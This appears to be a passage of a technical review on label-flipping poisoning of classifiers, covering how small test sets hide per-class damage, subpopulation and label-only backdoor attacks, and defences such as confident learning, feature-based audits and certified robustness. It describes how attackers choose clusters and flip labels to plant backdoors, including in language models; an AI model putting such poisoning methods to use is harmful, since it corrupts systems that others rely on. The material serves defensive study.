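Memorising flipped labels can also change how a model ranks examples, as it probably did in Lan and colleagues' neural network, so a developer should check recall again after moving the threshold.

### How many test items a class needs

The smaller a class is, the more its measured recall depends on which items happen to be in the test set. If a class has n independent test items and a recall of R, the usual 95% margin of error is

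1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n)

Dahme lists confusion matrices and per-class F1 scores among the checks that catch label flipping, but such checks may have very little data behind them. The truck class, for example, apparently has only 39 test items. At 90% recall, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 9.4 points either way. That formula is rough for small samples. The Wilson interval is more suitable, and it gives a range of about 76% to 96% for 35 correct answers out of 39.

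This is precise enough to catch a collapse like the one Dahme produced, but not a partial failure. The next table gives the number of items needed to detect a fall from 90% recall when the developer tests the two models on separate random samples. It assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

| Recall falls from 90% to | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|
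| 85% | about 690 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 60 |
| 50% | about 20 |

With 39 items in each sample, recall would have to fall to about 64% before the developer had an 80% chance of noticing.

Testing both models on the same items often requires fewer items than testing them on separate sets, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. McNemar's test ignores the items that both models get right or both get wrong, and compares the number that only the old model gets right with the number that only the new one does. Suppose recall on a class with 200 test items falls from 90% to 80%, because the new model gets 25 items wrong that the old one got right and corrects 5 of the old model's errors. The test statistic is (25 − 5)² / (25 + 5), or 13.3, and a value that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

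How many fewer items the developer needs depends on how consistent the changes are. If every changed item is a new error, about 76 items are enough to detect the same ten-point fall. If the new model gets 15% of the items newly wrong but 5% newly right, the developer needs about 155. If the two models' errors are unrelated, testing both on the same items doesn't reduce the number needed.

All these figures assume independent items. Suppose 200 bot flows come from ten campaigns of 20 flows each, and the correlation between results within a campaign is 0.5. The flows then provide about as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 19, independent ones. CICIDS2017 contains 128,025 distributed flood flows, but Campos counts them as a single experiment. A developer can measure recall on that one attack very precisely and still know little about recall on other attacks.

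### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same clean data can differ in their accuracy on each class, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A small drop in one class's accuracy may therefore come from this randomness rather than from flipped labels.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same kind of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Most of this variation was noise from the limited test set. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

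Jordan found that a fully trained network's errors on different images are nearly independent from run to run. If ε_i is the share of runs that get item i wrong, the variance of accuracy is then

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost exactly what Jordan observed. It also implies that recall on a small class varies much more than overall accuracy. If a class is about as hard as average, its recall would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 points with 1,000 test items and 2.3 points with 39.

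Some models vary far more than this. When Jordan stopped training after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.56 points, over twice what independent errors would produce. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) trained the language model XLNet to classify the sentiment of texts, using 100 random seeds. Its F1 score had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, about ten times the variation caused by the choice of test items.

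AUC can also be stable between runs when recall isn't. In *Adsorbate-Free Screening of Dissociative Water Adsorption on Nickel Nanoparticles* (2026), a chemistry study with no attack, AUC averaged 0.970 over five runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Recall at a fixed threshold averaged 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. With that much variation, a developer who saw recall drop by ten points would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

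The remedy is to train the reference model several times and measure the normal spread for each class. If recall is roughly normally distributed, a new clean run should fall within a certain number of standard deviations of the average 95% of the time:

| Clean reference runs | Normal range for a new run |
|---|---|
| 3 | within about 5.0 standard deviations |
| 5 | within about 3.0 |
| 10 | within about 2.4 |

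A few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the range is wide. In the nickel study, recall would have to fall below about 52% to be clearly unusual. The developer could detect smaller changes by training the new model several times and averaging the results.

### False alarms when testing many classes

The more classes a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to fail by chance. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across K classes is 1 − 0.95^K, which is about 40% for ten classes and over 99% for 100.

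The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less but requires more data for each class. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with separate samples takes about 200 items for one class, 340 per class when testing ten, and 475 per class when testing 100.

Testing every cell of the confusion matrix is even more demanding, because ten classes have 90 possible kinds of error and 100 classes have 9,900. It is more efficient to test each class's recall first and look at individual cells only for the classes that fail. The developer can then collect new trusted items for those classes and repeat the test, which removes most of the failures caused by chance.

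Chance alone can cause large changes in per-class recall on ImageNet. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a finding by Picard that ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over 50 training runs. The usual test set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. If errors are independent, an average class's recall would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the class whose recall fell most between two clean runs would lose about 14 points.

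### Collecting more items from rare classes

If a class makes up only 0.5% of traffic, a developer would have to label about 40,000 random flows to get 200 examples of it. Sampling the class separately takes much less labeling, but the developer must find the examples without relying on the suspect labels or the model under test. If the developer collects only bots that the detector has flagged, for example, the detector's recall will look perfect. The developer can avoid this problem by taking examples from analysts' reports or by carrying out attacks on a test network.

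Adding bots to the test set doesn't bias recall for bots, as long as they resemble the bots in real traffic, but it does raise precision. The reference model in the earlier example has 90% precision for bots when they make up 2% of the traffic. With equal numbers of test items in all four classes, its precision for bots would be 99.7%.

Arp and colleagues suggest using MCC when a dataset contains too many malicious items, but Opitz shows that MCC also depends on the class shares. For the poisoned detector, MCC for bots against other traffic is 0.30 when bots make up 2% of the flows and 0.23 when they make up half. It is better to correct precision directly. Opitz gives a formula for this:

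precision = (class recall × class's share of real traffic) / (share of real traffic that the model assigns to the class)

The developer can measure the denominator, the share of flows the model labels as bots, by running the model on ordinary, unlabeled traffic. Bots make up 2% of traffic, and the reference model has 90% recall on them and labels 2% of all flows as bots. The formula gives a precision of 0.90 × 0.02 / 0.02, or 90%, whatever the mix of classes in the test set.

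The test set still needs many benign items. The reference model misclassifies one benign flow in 400 as bot traffic, so a sample of 200 benign flows would probably contain no such error, and the developer could not tell this model from one that never raises a false alarm.

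## Damage that per-class scores miss

Recall can stay high for every class even when an attack succeeds. The test labels may contain the same flips as the training labels. Even if the test labels are correct, the damage may be limited to a small group within a class, or to inputs that the test set doesn't contain.

### When the test labels are flipped too

Developers often split one labelled collection into training and test sets, so an attacker who flips labels before the split corrupts both. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls a classifier's error rate on correct labels its risk, and its error rate on possibly faulty labels its disagreement rate. A developer with a corrupted test set can measure only the disagreement rate. How much that rate misleads the developer depends on which test labels are wrong.

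Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, and an attacker has relabelled a random 30% of all malware as benign in both the training and test data. The poisoned detector catches 60% of malware and flags 1% of benign files.

| Score | True value | Measured on the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Malware recall | 600 of 1,000 (60.0%) | 420 of 700 (60.0%) |
| False alarm rate | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) | 270 of 9,300 (2.9%) |
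| Malware precision | 600 of 690 (87.0%) | 420 of 690 (60.9%) |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Recall is still right because the 700 files that kept their malware label are a random sample of all the genuine malware. Research on data in which only some positive items have labels often relies on the same assumption. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) explains that if every positive item is equally likely to be labelled, the labelled items have the same distribution as all the positive ones. Flips from benign to malware would break this assumption, because the files labelled as malware would then include benign ones.

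Flipped labels do distort the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. The test files labelled benign include 300 malicious ones, which the detector flags as often as any other malware. A false alarm limit of 0.1% allows about nine flagged files among the 9,300 labelled benign, so a threshold that meets this limit can catch at most about 3% of malware. If a developer set the working threshold on this data, the detector would miss nearly all malware.

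### A family missing from its class

Random flips are the easier case. According to Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, most data with partly labelled positives has selection biases, for example because people label the more obvious cases. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, assume that the chance of a label depends on some of an item's attributes. An attacker who relabels a whole malware family creates an extreme case of this dependence, since the chance of a correct label drops to zero for that family.

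Suppose 100 of the 1,000 malicious files belong to one family, and the attacker gets every file in that family labelled benign throughout the data. A reference detector, trained on correct labels, catches 95% of every family. The poisoned detector catches 95% of the other 900 malicious files and none of the 100. Both detectors flag 1% of the 9,000 benign files.

| Score | Reference, true | Reference, measured | Poisoned, true | Poisoned, measured |
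|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware recall | 95.0% | 95.0% | 85.5% | 95.0% |
| False alarm rate | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.6% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 98.7% |

The poisoned detector's measured recall is 855 out of 900, or 95%, but its true recall is 855 out of 1,000, or 85.5%. The test set labels the family's 100 files "benign", so the recall calculation excludes them and the detector's failure to flag them counts as correct. A larger test set with the same labeling error would make the recall estimate more precise but no more accurate.

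A developer choosing between the two detectors would prefer the poisoned one, which has the same measured recall and about half as many apparent false alarms. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) warns of a similar mistake, in which treating every unlabelled item as negative leads to choosing the wrong model. An analyst could find evidence of the attack by examining the reference detector's 185 apparent false alarms by hand, because 95 of them come from a single malware family.

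To correct for missing test labels, Dervovic (2025) fills them in several times in *Model Evaluation in the Dark* and reports a distribution of plausible values for precision, recall and AUC. But a developer has to know which labels are missing, and flipped labels look the same as correct ones.

### Small groups within a class

A trusted test set solves the problem of wrong test labels, but a class's recall is itself an average over the groups within the class:

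class recall = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + … + w_G R_G

Here w_g is the share of the class's test items in group g, and R_g is the recall on that group. If a family makes up 2% of the malware in a test set, a classifier that misses every sample from that family loses at most two points of malware recall. Class recall can therefore hide a failure on one family, just as overall accuracy can hide a failure on one class.

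Jagielski and colleagues designed attacks on such groups, which the attacker can choose in two ways. If the data has annotations, such as age or education, the attacker picks a combination of them. Otherwise, the attacker trains a network on similar data, represents each item by the values in the network's last layer, reduces these to a few dimensions and sorts the items into clusters, usually 100. In both cases, the attacker then takes items from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

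The table shows the results of attacks that added one mislabelled item for each item already in a cluster. About half of the cluster's labels are then wrong, which is the point at which an ideal classifier would switch to the wrong label. Damage is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on unseen test items from the cluster. The last column gives the average fall on all other test items in the attacks on the five worst-hit clusters.

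| Data | Model | Damage, worst group | Average, worst five | Average, worst ten | Fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small network | 34.8 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Large network, all layers trained | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| Faces | Large network, last layer trained | 22.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| Faces | Large network, all layers trained | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 2.9 |
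| Film reviews | Language model, last layers trained | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews | Language model, all layers trained | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Census records | Small network | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 | 1.4 |

The most damaging of these attacks added 126 images, about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, and raised the error on one CIFAR-10 group by 74 points. (The paper's introduction gives 74% as the error itself.) If the group was as common in the test data as in the training data, it had about 50 of the 10,000 test images. Even if they all belonged to one class, that class's recall would fall by only about 3.7 points and overall accuracy by 0.4, not counting the damage to other images. A developer could easily attribute such small drops to a slightly worse training run.

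These are the worst results among many groups, and small test groups make the worst result look worse by chance. One group of faces, defined by annotations, lost exactly 40 points at all three attack strengths. Two errors on five images would explain that. Chance can't explain a 74-point fall on about 50 images, but most groups lost much less.

The attack also depended on clustering the data by features similar to those the victim model used. On the small CIFAR-10 network, clusters based on the last layer led to an average loss of 32.7 points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 18.7 for clusters based on raw pixels. When the attacker of the large network used a different network to find the clusters, damage to the worst group fell from 74 points to 16.

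An attacker who has compromised the training system can wait until late in training to flip labels. *(A)iSpy* (2026) flipped labels only in the last two passes through the data and still got the model to give almost all of a chosen cluster the attacker's label, with little effect on other items.

### Why local decisions are hard to defend

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no algorithm alone can fully protect some kinds of model. They assume that the data consists of k separate groups and that the model gives each group a single label, based only on the training labels within it. To make the fewest errors, the model has to give each group its majority label.

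The attacker finds the group with the fewest training examples and adds a copy of each example with the opposite label. Half of the group's labels are now wrong, and one more wrong label would put them in the majority. No learning algorithm can determine whether the original or the added labels are correct, because either case could produce the same training data.

The smallest of k groups can hold at most n/k of the n training examples, so the attacker never needs more than n/k copies. If one group is much rarer than the others, far fewer are enough. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the attacker needs at most 200 copies. If the rarest group makes up 1% of the data, 20 copies are enough with over 99% probability.

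Nearest-neighbour classifiers and some very flexible linear models behave in this local way, and there is some evidence that neural networks do too. Real networks don't fit the assumption perfectly, since no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments, even with two mislabelled items for every original one. The proof covers only defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully annotated validation set might reveal an attack, but its builders would have to know which groups an attacker might choose.

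### Which models and groups are most vulnerable

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to attack. They ran 1,626 experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities, using annotations to define the groups. Their attack is label flipping in the strict sense because they changed existing labels instead of adding examples.

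Damage was generally greater in larger models. With two thirds of a group's labels flipped, average damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest for census records, 45% higher for comments and 22% higher for photographs. With half of the labels flipped, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. A larger model can bend its boundary around the group, whereas in a small model, correctly labelled examples near the group help hold the boundary in place.

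The size of the group mattered too:

- The smallest groups of comments and photographs were hard to damage. They lost an average of only 4 and 9 points, even though the tests included attacks that flipped most of their labels.
- Medium-sized groups showed the largest differences between models. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, a very small language model lost 2 points and a medium-sized one lost 82.
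- Large groups suffered heavily in every model. With two thirds of the labels flipped, damage to large groups of comments differed by only 2 points between models.

This is partly reassuring, because class recall is least likely to reveal damage to the smallest groups. But the clusters that Jagielski and colleagues attacked were also small, with about 30 to 200 examples, and many were badly damaged. Clusters based on a network's internal representations contain examples with similar representations, while people who share an annotation, such as hair colour, may have very different ones.

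In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found that a group's size did not predict how vulnerable it was to attacks on linear SVMs. Their attacks added examples with chosen features as well as chosen labels. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the attacker had to add examples equal to about 5% of the training set to make the model misclassify half of the group that was easiest to attack, but almost 36% for the hardest.

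The best predictor was how much a model's loss on clean data had to rise before it misclassified the group. If the rise was small, the attacker could move the boundary across the group without disturbing many other items. A developer with clean data could estimate this rise for each group and test the most exposed groups first. However, Rose and colleagues tested the predictor only on linear models with two classes.

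### Backdoors made with labels alone

Subpopulation attacks cause errors on ordinary inputs, so a developer can find the damage by testing inputs from the targeted group. But a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, and an ordinary test set has none. FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack by Jha and colleagues, worked on almost every triggered image when 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped. With 1% flipped, it still worked on 87.2% of triggered images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.7 percentage points.

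The trigger can be almost invisible. The wave pattern that Dey and Islam used changed 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but none by more than 6 brightness levels out of 255. When trucks carried this pattern, a network trained on clean labels classified only 0.1% of them as deer, while the poisoned network classified almost all of them as deer. A developer who knew the trigger could make this comparison in minutes, but there are far too many possible patterns to try them all.

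Per-class scores might still show side effects of the attack. Neither study reports per-class recall on ordinary images, so the evidence that the model still classifies those images correctly is its overall accuracy. Dey and Islam found that accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5% with 3% of labels flipped. Most of the flips in the truck attack were on truck images, and they mislabeled about 26% of those images. If the whole 3.1-point loss was on trucks, one of ten classes, their recall fell by 31 points, which a developer checking each class would notice. If the loss was spread across all ten classes, the model would look slightly worse. In either case, the developer could not tell from the scores that a trigger exists.

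### What finer slices can find

Developers could respond by measuring recall on smaller slices of the test data, which they can define in several ways. This works for attacks on groups if a slice matches the attacked group closely enough and has enough trusted test items.

Measuring recall for each malware family or type of network attack would reveal the damage to the family in the earlier example, as long as its test files had the right labels. The family names also have to be right. Bai and colleagues found that two automatic naming programs often agreed on the wrong family, and combining families in one score dilutes the damage to each. Recall can't be measured separately for a new family that nobody has named.

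A developer can group test items by source, such as the network, sensor or submission channel they came from. This helps when an attacker controls the labels from one source and the items from that source have something in common. An attacker who submits items through many channels can avoid creating a pattern tied to one source.

Clustering can find groups that nobody thought to list. The developer should cluster with a model that was not trained on the suspect labels, because training on flipped labels can move the attacked items' features towards those of the target class. Even then, the developer's clusters may not match the attacker's. Suppose recall falls by 74 points on a group of 50 test images, which adds 37 errors. If the developer's clusters spread those images evenly over five slices of 100 images, recall in each slice falls by only 7.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from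 chance.

The number of possible slices grows much faster than the amount of test data. Rose and colleagues combined up to three features of the census records and got 4,338 groups, but had only 7,692 test records to measure them on. One record can belong to many groups, so the same data can be used in several tests. But if each test had a 5% false alarm rate, about 217 groups would appear to fail even if nothing was wrong. Slices made by clustering may have no test data, as happened with some of the 400 clusters that Jagielski and colleagues made.

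Correcting for many tests further increases the number of trusted items needed. When testing 100 slices, a developer would need 475 trusted items per slice, or 47,500 in total, to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Detecting a fall to 50% would take only about 47 per slice, or 4,700 in total. Slicing is therefore practical for detecting collapse in a few dozen known groups, but looking for partial damage in groups that nobody has identified requires far more trusted items.

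Splitting the test set into smaller groups does not reliably reveal an attack on a single item, such as the one that made detectors flag TikTok. Recall on one item can only be 0% or 100%, and a single error is weak evidence of an attack because a detector with 95% recall misses one malicious file in 20 even without one. Developers can keep a list of important items, such as popular apps, and check each one after every update. If several clean reference models classify an item correctly and several newly trained models all get it wrong, an attack is a plausible explanation. But this works only for items the developer already has, and the attacker may want the detector to miss a malicious program that nobody else has seen.

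## Finding flipped labels and limiting their effect

Per-class scores can show a developer that a classifier fails on a class, but not which training labels caused the failure. The developer then has to find the wrong labels or train in a way that limits their effect.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* proposes a simple repair that compares each training example with the k most similar other examples. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold of at least one half, the method gives the example that label. It assumes that attackers flip the labels of examples far from the boundary between classes, where correctly labelled neighbours can outnumber mislabelled ones.

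The table shows what happens to four malicious files with k = 5 and a threshold of 60%.

| Malicious file | Recorded label | Labels of its neighbours | Label after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone flipped file | Benign | 4 malicious, 1 benign | Malicious (repaired) |
| A flipped file among other flipped files | Benign | 1 malicious, 4 benign | Benign (missed) |
| A correctly labelled file in the same group | Malicious | 1 malicious, 4 benign | Benign (new error) |
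| A rare kind of malware that resembles benign files | Malicious | 2 malicious, 3 benign | Benign (new error) |

Once most labels in a group are wrong, the repair flips the remaining correct ones. Clustering is also why Lan and colleagues' neighbour filter failed against many copies of one app.

Even without an attack, the method can wrongly relabel much of a rare class. According to the paper, it should relabel similar fractions of both classes where they overlap, but this is true only if the classes are about equally common there. Suppose that 30% of the examples in a region belong to a rare class, k is 10, and the method requires a majority. If neighbours are independent draws, it will wrongly relabel about 85% of the rare class's examples in that region and only 5% of the common class's. A very small class can disappear. The corrected CICIDS2017 has 11 Heartbleed flows, so with k = 25,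 each has at most 10 Heartbleed neighbours. If the other 15 are benign, the method relabels all 11 flows as benign.

The experiments used a linear classifier, 100 training examples and three two-class datasets. A greedy attack that flipped 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. With the repair, error returned to about its clean level on the cancer and spam data and stayed slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, the repair made the classifier slightly worse. The researchers chose k using 100 trusted examples, and the best k was larger when more labels were flipped. The smaller class made up at least 37% of each dataset, so the experiments didn't test rare classes.

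### Repairing malware labels with trusted examples

Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2020), in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, relied much more on trusted data. They used 60% of the apps in three Android collections for training, 20% as trusted examples and 20% for testing. Their attack sorted the training apps into two clusters and flipped the labels of apps that fitted their cluster poorly.

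Researchers tested two repairs for flipped labels. In the voting repair, three models learn from the trusted apps and predict a label for each training app, and the recorded label counts as a fourth vote. In the clustering repair, a neural network trained on the trusted apps labels the training apps. The method then keeps the apps whose new labels agree well with how the apps cluster.

The table gives the percentage of malware that the final detector missed on the Drebin collection. Intents are messages between parts of an app.

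| Features | No repair | Nearest neighbours | Voting | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| System calls | 16.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Intents | 49.2 | 39.1 | 10.2 | 2.0 |

Average accuracy across the feature types was about 95% to 98.5% with the clustering repair, depending on the collection, and 77% to 80% with nearest-neighbour relabelling.

A low miss rate alone doesn't show that a repair worked, because a detector that flags nearly everything also misses very little. When Taheri and colleagues used only 300 intent features on Drebin, the clustering repair cut the miss rate to 0.5% but scored only 45.6% on the paper's average of precision and the share of benign apps correctly passed. The comparison also favours the new repairs, which learn directly from the trusted apps. A baseline detector trained on those apps alone would have shown whether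 the repaired labels added anything.

### Confident learning

A developer without trusted examples can compare each recorded label with a prediction from a model that never saw that label. *Confident Learning* (2019) turns this idea into a systematic method:

1. Split the training data into parts. Predict the classes in each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, average the probability that the models give it among the examples recorded as that class. This average becomes the class's threshold.
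3. Flag an example if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold and its own class is not a stronger candidate.
4. Count the flagged examples for each pair of classes to estimate how often one class carries another's label.

Suppose that files labelled malicious have an average malicious probability of 0.70, and files labelled benign have an average benign probability of 0.95. The method flags a file labelled benign if its malicious probability is 0.75, which is above the 0.70 average. It doesn't flag one with a malicious probability of 0.60, even though that file is more likely malicious than benign according to the models. Separate thresholds help with classes that are difficult to predict. They also adjust when random flips lower all the probabilities for one class.

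Clustered flips can still defeat the method, because the models learn the same false pattern from the other parts of the data. If an attacker flips 62.5% of the labels in one malware family, an ideal model gives that family a malicious probability of 0.375. This is far below the 0.70 threshold, so the method finds none of the flips.

*Confident Learning* found existing label problems in ImageNet, MNIST and Amazon reviews, and improved models by training them on cleaned data. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flagged and those that people recognised.

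### Auditing labels with independent features

Any check that compares similar examples depends on how it measures similarity. Developers often use features from a network trained on the suspect labels, which can hide the flips.

In October 2026, Dey and Islam measured this effect on FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack. They scored each training label by the share of the image's neighbours that disagreed with it, and changed only the features used to find those neighbours. In an attack that turned dogs into cats, the AUC (here, the chance that a flipped label looks more suspicious than a correct one) was:

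- 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, barely better than guessing
- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels
- 0.995 with features from the same kind of network trained on correct labels, a control that a real defender would not have.

Dey and Islam's most effective audit compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of each class. To limit the influence of flipped labels on an average, it leaves out the 20% of the class's images furthest from a provisional average and recalculates. It then deletes images that match another class much better than their recorded one. The table compares this audit with SPECTRE, an established defence that looks for unusual examples in the poisoned network's features. After applying each defence, they retrained the classifier on the remaining images.

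| Attack | Defence | Images deleted (of 50,000) | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

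Detection scores did not reliably predict these results. In a test on the dog attack where both methods used the same features and deleted the same number of images, confident learning had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But the attack success rate was 67.3% after confident learning and about 26% after the audit. AUC measures the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but a developer deletes only the few per cent that look most suspicious.

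An attacker who knows which audit the developer uses can avoid it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose flips that looked normal to the class-average audit, that audit caught only 1.4% of them in the dog attack, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5%. Catching more flips also helped little against such attackers. In one test, raising the share caught from 28.4% to 45.0% changed the attack's success by only about two points.

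The audit added about 8% to the computation needed to train once, and producing the features required no retraining. But DINOv2 already represents images like those in CIFAR-10 well enough for a simple neighbour vote in its features to classify them with 96.3% accuracy. The audit may work much less well on medical scans or satellite images. For network traffic, CoLD also learns its features without labels.

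### The cost of deleting correct examples

To catch 90% of the flips, each method also had to delete some correctly labelled images:

| Method | Correct images deleted, truck attack | Correct images deleted, dog attack |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages with DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Images with the highest training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

Dey and Islam needed the true list of flips to find these cutoffs. At a threshold a developer could set without that list, the class-average audit caught 91.3% of flips in the truck attack but only 67.7% in the dog attack.

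CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so these figures can't show how much the methods would harm a rare class. Deleting 20% of every class, as SPECTRE did here, would remove about 36 of Dahme's 182 truck recordings. A method with one cutoff for all classes could remove far more of those recordings if they look unusual.

Several papers warn about this harm without measuring it. *LEMoN* (2024), which describes a detector for mislabelled images and text, notes that these detectors may flag legitimate examples from minority classes, and recommends expert review instead of automatic deletion. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) cautions that cleaning can fail on a rare kind of example when most of its few labels are wrong. It suggests collecting several new labels for rare examples, since dropping them makes the model worse on similar cases.

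*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) considers a dataset of 50,000 examples with 5,000 wrong labels. A detector that finds every error with 25% precision would delete 15,000 correct examples. (The paper gives a higher figure, which is inconsistent with 25% precision.) A detector that finds 70% of the errors with 35% precision would delete 6,500 correct examples and leave 1,500 errors.

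Overall scores can also hide the benefits of cleaning. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to look for wrong labels among 870,514 apps. All three flagged 7,598 of them, less than 1%. Removing these apps lowered AUC by 0.0003, and no way of removing flagged apps raised it. The paper explains that so few corrections could hardly affect a score for 261,155 test apps, that deletion also removed useful information, and that the test labels also contained errors.

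### Guarantees against a limited number of flips

Certified defences guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to r training labels, and they do this without trying to find the wrong labels. If the attacker has already flipped no more than r, the prediction is the one the method would have made from the original labels, although it could still be wrong.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* achieves this by adding random flips of its own. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier, and repeating this for every possible set of flips. The final prediction is the majority vote of these classifiers, weighted by how likely each set is. An attacker who changes a few labels barely alters the mix of random label sets, so a large majority will survive. If the winning class gets a share p of the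 vote in a two-class problem, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

At q = 0.4, a 90% majority guarantees the prediction against 6 flips and a 99% majority against 19, while a 60% majority guarantees nothing. A calculation that takes more compute certifies about twice as many flips. Raising q lets a given majority withstand more flips, but the extra noise makes large majorities harder to achieve.

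Training all those classifiers would be impossible, so the method uses a linear model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which allows a bound on the vote to be calculated directly. Flipped labels could corrupt the model's features, so the features must be learned from other data or without labels.

With 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, 23 or fewer flips were enough to change an ordinary classifier's prediction on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier's prediction was correct and guaranteed not to change under 23 flips on 81.3% of them. On CIFAR-10, its predictions were correct and guaranteed against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels, on half of the test images. The protection reduced accuracy on two handwritten digits from 99.1% to 94.5%.

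In partition aggregation, the developer splits the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a vote among the classifiers. Each flipped label can affect only one classifier. If 71 of 100 classifiers vote for the winning class and 20 for the runner-up, no set of 25 flips can change the result.

That calculation assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand. With this method, 10 parts guaranteed the median CIFAR-10 test image against up to 26.5% more flips than 1,000 parts did under the old assumption.

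Both voting methods give a lower limit on the number of flips needed to change a prediction. The exact method from Sabanayagam and colleagues finds the true number, but its result is certain only for infinitely wide neural networks. For networks of finite width, the result holds with a probability that rises with the width. The method can also find the worst damage one set of flips could do to the whole test set, which is closer to a real attack than choosing new flips for each test item.

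Exact certification is slow. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes the original method as practical only for two classes and 20 to 40 labels in total. The 2026 successor by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues reduced the calculation enough to handle MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it still assumes infinitely wide networks.

### Guarantees for each class

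These papers mainly report guarantees for the whole test set. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly and is guaranteed to still label correctly if an attacker flips up to r training labels. Like ordinary accuracy, it can be high even when no item in a rare class has that guarantee.

A program that always gives the same answer is immune to any number of flips, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* uses such a program as a baseline. On Dahme's vehicle recordings, a program that always answered "car" would have a certified accuracy of about 84% against unlimited flips, but would never recognise a truck.

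Rare classes are also harder to protect. If a classifier can't predict a class that has no training labels, an attacker can always eliminate a class by flipping all of its labels. CICIDS2017 has only 11 Heartbleed flows, so no Heartbleed prediction from a classifier trained on them could be guaranteed against 11 flips, whatever the size of the dataset.

Developers could report guarantees by class without a new method. The voting methods already calculate a guarantee for each test item, so developers would only have to group the results by true class. With the exact method, they could run the worst-case calculation on only one class's test items to find the lowest value to which a given number of flips could reduce that class's recall.

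### Finding malicious participants in federated learning

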